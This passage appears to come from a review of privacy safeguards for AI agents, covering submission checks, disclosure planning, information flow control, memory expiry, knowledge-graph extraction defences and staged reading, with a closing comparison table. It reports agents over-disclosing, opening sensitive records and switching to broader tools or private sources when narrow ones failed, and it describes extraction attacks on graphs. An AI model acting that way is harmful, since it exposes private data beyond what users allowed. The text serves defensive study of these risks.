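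Without a safeguard, agents completed the task and disclosed nothing unauthorised in only 10.3% of runs. Cheong and colleagues then applied least privilege in writing, by listing the permitted sources and telling the agent to leave unavailable fields blank. This raised the figure to 23.3%, but the overall success rate fell to 29.8%. The paper gives the success rate without the safeguard as 41.1% in one place and 52.8% in another, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some agents wrote "N/A" in required fields, which made the form invalid.

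The test counts any unfinished form as a failure, even though a good assistant might stop and ask the user for the missing number. It also uses instructions rather than real permissions. In the medical scenario, the strict instruction ended unauthorised disclosure, but agents still opened sensitive records. A login without access to those records would also have stopped agents from opening them.

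A check at submission did better. A separate model, GPT-5.5, compared the finished form with the user's summary and cleared any optional field whose contents did not come from the summary. In 120 runs with three agents, the average over-disclosure score fell from 32.4 to 1.2 out of 100, and a similar score for other people's details fell from 43.9 to 1.4. Task success stayed at 65.0%, as expected, because the check never changes required fields.

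That exemption is also the check's main weakness. GPT-5.4 put an employer's name and a job title into a required field, and both passed the check. A website could exploit this by making more fields required. The check also runs only after the agent has read the private records. Cheong and colleagues make the same criticism of asking a person to approve the finished form.

### Planning each disclosure

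Staab and colleagues have the agent consider privacy before it acts. Their system, PrivacyFlow, lists each piece of information the agent plans to use or share, along with its source, its original purpose and the recipient. It then predicts what the recipient could work out by combining the message with what they already know. Depending on the result, it approves, revises or blocks the plan, or asks the user.

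Across six models, this reduced the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80%. A simple privacy instruction, which the researchers tried on three of the models, changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points and made Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly worse. With the full system, the share of Gemini's task series without a leak rose from 52.9% to 75.1%, while its average usefulness fell only from 0.970 to 0.942. DeepSeek V3.2's usefulness fell much more, from 0.902 to 0.716.

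Planning made Gemini's runs take 3.9 times as long. GPT-5.4 asked for approval in 89% of tasks. Another model played the user in this test and accepted most plans, and a real user would probably soon stop reading the requests. No software outside the model forces the agent to follow the approved plan, so the agent can still share something the plan didn't include.

### Information flow control

Information flow control uses fixed rules, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgment about each message. In a simple version, software outside the model marks the session as confidential when the agent opens Ben's ticket. It then blocks any tool call that would send data to a less protected place, such as a web search engine, whether or not the call mentions Ben. This is Bell and LaPadula's rule against writing to less secret places, applied to an AI agent.

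Staab and colleagues describe two systems based on this approach. FIDES gives an agent's planning software labels for confidentiality and integrity. CaMeL uses capabilities, permissions that control where data may go, and also protects against prompt injection. Li and Xu object that such systems allow or block a whole flow when it might be enough to remove one detail. They add that a simple private-or-public label doesn't distinguish an email address from a cancer diagnosis.

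More detailed labels could solve the second problem, but someone has to assign them. The messages in Staab and colleagues' test environment had no privacy labels, so the agent had to infer from context who was allowed to know a secret. Most real mailboxes also lack such labels. If Ben's ticket isn't labeled confidential, the system won't mark the session.

Strict marking also blocks harmless work. Many of the tasks in *MosaicLeaks* require a web search that depends on something in a private document. A marked session could not run that search even if its wording revealed nothing. The company can block less of this work by having the agent do its public searches first. It can also open Ben's ticket in a separate session that may return only a team name from a fixed list. The separate session suits the search for system owners but not a task that needs a written report.

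### Expiry dates, tags and separate memories

An expiry date makes the memory system delete a note automatically. The company could delete the agent's working notes when the list of system owners is finished and keep only the list. A summary based on several notes should expire when the first of those notes does, unless the system rewrites it without that note. Otherwise, the summary could still mention Ben's sick leave after the note about it has been deleted.

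An agent that deletes too much can end up reading more. Suppose an agent has to open ten tickets to find out which team runs payroll, and someone asks the same question every month. If it keeps nothing, it will open tickets 120 times in a year. If it saves only the team's name, it will open ten. So it is usually better to keep the answer and delete the ticket contents, perhaps with a log of ticket numbers for an auditor.

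The evidence for putting expiry dates on an agent's notes is indirect. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added more facts that were inappropriate to share to GPT-5's memory, it revealed a larger share of them, so a smaller memory should help. But Jarin and colleagues found that some assistants still gave personal details two days after the researchers deleted the saved memory. A company should therefore test whether its system deletes expired notes.

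A tag on each saved fact would record its source, purpose and permitted readers, so that the system could keep Eva's taxi receipt out of an answer about summer cover. PrivacyFlow is the closest tested method, but it works out the source and purpose again for each task. Staab and colleagues traced 200 of its failures and found that 63% began in the step that plans the task and describes the data. Writing the tag when the agent first saves a fact might be more reliable because the source is still available, but a wrong tag would then affect every later task.

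An agent with separate memories keeps notes from the ownership search in one store and notes for personnel questions in another. When a manager asks who has been unreliable, the agent can't retrieve Ben's ticket from the first store. This protection fails if the manager can query both stores, since Patil and colleagues showed that a questioner could combine facts held by separate agents. Separation also prevents the agent from making useful connections, such as noticing that the only person who can repair payroll is about to go on leave.

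### Defences for knowledge graphs

*Graphs Don't Stay Secret* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against a user who tries to recover the links around a particular person or thing in a knowledge graph. The user's success was scored from 0 to 100, combining the share of true links the user found with the share of reported links that were right. With no defence, the user scored 66.1 against a system based on GPT-4o-mini.

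Telling the model not to disclose the graph barely changed the score, which was 65.6. Telling it to paraphrase lowered the score to about 64, and telling it to refuse suspicious requests lowered it to 60.1. On another model, adding random noise to its word choice lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.0 but made ordinary answers about 14% worse.

With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini did refuse the blunt requests to list the graph's contents that had worked in Liu and colleagues' earlier study. A company that tested this system only against such requests would have wrongly concluded that it was safe. The same requests still got Qwen3 to reveal about half of the pairs of people and things linked in the Enron graph.

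Song and colleagues got better results by changing how the system presents records to the model. They gave every record the same number, which makes the records harder to tell apart, and added false names that the model should ignore when it answers ordinary questions. Together, these changes cut the score to 16.8 for GPT-4o-mini and 15.5 for Qwen3, with little effect on ordinary answers.

But the protection is weaker than the low score suggests. With Qwen3, the questioner still found about 53% of the true links, although only 9% of the reported links were correct. Someone who already knows a little about Eva might be able to pick out the true links, while others might believe something false about her. The defence also doesn't protect against the manager's ordinary question about summer cover, because it is designed to leave ordinary answers unchanged.

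### Does an exploring agent have to look first?

The main objection to limits on reading is that an exploring agent can't know what is relevant until it has looked. For example, the ticket that identifies payroll's owner might be titled "Urgent!!", and a rule written in advance could exclude it. People who investigate fraud or software faults also follow clues from one record to the next, and a fixed list of permitted records could stop them when a clue leads to a record that isn't on it.

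The objection is stronger for individual records than for types of information. Before the payroll search begins, nobody knows which ticket contains the answer, but the company knows it wants a team name, not a diagnosis, so it can hide sensitive fields without knowing which tickets will matter.

In staged reading, the agent first sees file names, titles and lists of fields, then requests particular contents and states why it needs them. Suppose a search for "payroll" returns 412 tickets, and 5% of them mention someone's health. An agent that opens all 412 will read about 21 tickets with health information. An agent that opens only the ten most promising will read 0.5 on average, assuming those ten are no more likely than the rest to mention someone's health. They may well be more likely to, since people often contact payroll about sick pay.

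Many agents already read in stages. The agent in *MosaicLeaks* sees titles and short extracts before it chooses five documents to read. According to Wu and colleagues, agents commonly load a skill's short description first, then its instructions, and finally its code. Neither study compared staged and unrestricted reading, so they don't show how much privacy staged reading protects or how many answers it causes agents to miss. In *PrivacyPeek*, some agents requested whole records even though they could have listed the fields first, so software would have to enforce the stages.

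Even enforced stages can fail when titles or file names reveal too much or too little. A title such as "Sick pay wrong since March" reveals the problem before anyone opens the ticket. The company could show only a category, but the agent would then have less information for deciding which tickets to open. If half the files have names like "notes" or "final version", the agent must either open many of them or give up.

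Requiring an agent to state why it needs data may also provide little protection, because the agent can always write a reason and a person who receives hundreds of requests will probably approve most of them. A fixed limit, such as ten tickets per system unless a human approves more, is easier to enforce. But Eva's calendar entry, taxi receipt and handover ticket could each pass such a check and together still suggest an illness.

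An agent also needs an acceptable way to stop when it can't finish a task. Parkinson and colleagues saw models turn to broader tools after narrow ones failed, and Cheong and colleagues saw agents search private sources for a missing item. The payroll agent should be able to report that it couldn't find a system's owner. If the owners of three out of 80 systems remain unidentified, making a few phone calls would be better than letting the agent read everyone's messages.

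Staged reading helps least when nobody knows in advance what kind of information will matter. For example, an agent might need to read complaints, workloads and exit interviews to find out why employees are leaving. The company would have to decide whether the question justifies such broad reading. If it does, the company could keep the session confidential, check the report before sharing it and delete the agent's notes afterwards.

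### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy instruction | Some out-of-scope reading | More than half of the exposures in *PrivacyPeek* | Several tests, with inconsistent results |
| Privilege labels on tools | Some early use of broad tools | Later use of the same tools | One large test of tool choice, not of reading |
| Narrow queries and restricted views | Access to hidden fields | Sensitive facts in the visible fields | Tested as an option, not as an enforced limit |
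| Access tied to a purpose | Reading for unrelated tasks | Vague or false purposes | Indirectly, through agent skills |
| Instruction not to identify anyone | Most accidental identification | Guesses about people whose names the agent already has | One test with small invented tables |
| Rewriting tool calls | Unnecessary details in requests | Details the software misses, and all earlier reading | One study, with 20 tasks run to the end |
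| Training against leaky searches | Most revealing searches | Leaks by other routes | One study of small models, with a second judge |
| Check at submission | Most unauthorised details in optional fields | Required fields, and all earlier reading | 120 runs in four scenarios |
| Planning each disclosure | More than half of leaks | Planning mistakes and departures from the plan | Nearly 1,000 invented task series |
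| Information flow control | Forbidden flows of correctly labelled data | Missing labels, and inferences from permitted data | Strong theory, but uncertain cost to office work |
| Expiry dates | Reuse of old notes | Harm before deletion, and forgotten copies | Indirect evidence only |
| Source and purpose tags | Use of a saved fact in the wrong task | Wrong or missing tags | Indirectly, through planning |
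| Separate memories | Accidental mixing of tasks | Questions put to several memories | Indirectly, through separate agents |
| Changed presentation of graph records | Accurate copying of links | True links among false ones, and ordinary questions | One study with two models |
| Staged reading | Opening records that titles can rule out | Revealing titles, weak reasons and inference | In use, but not tested as a safeguard |
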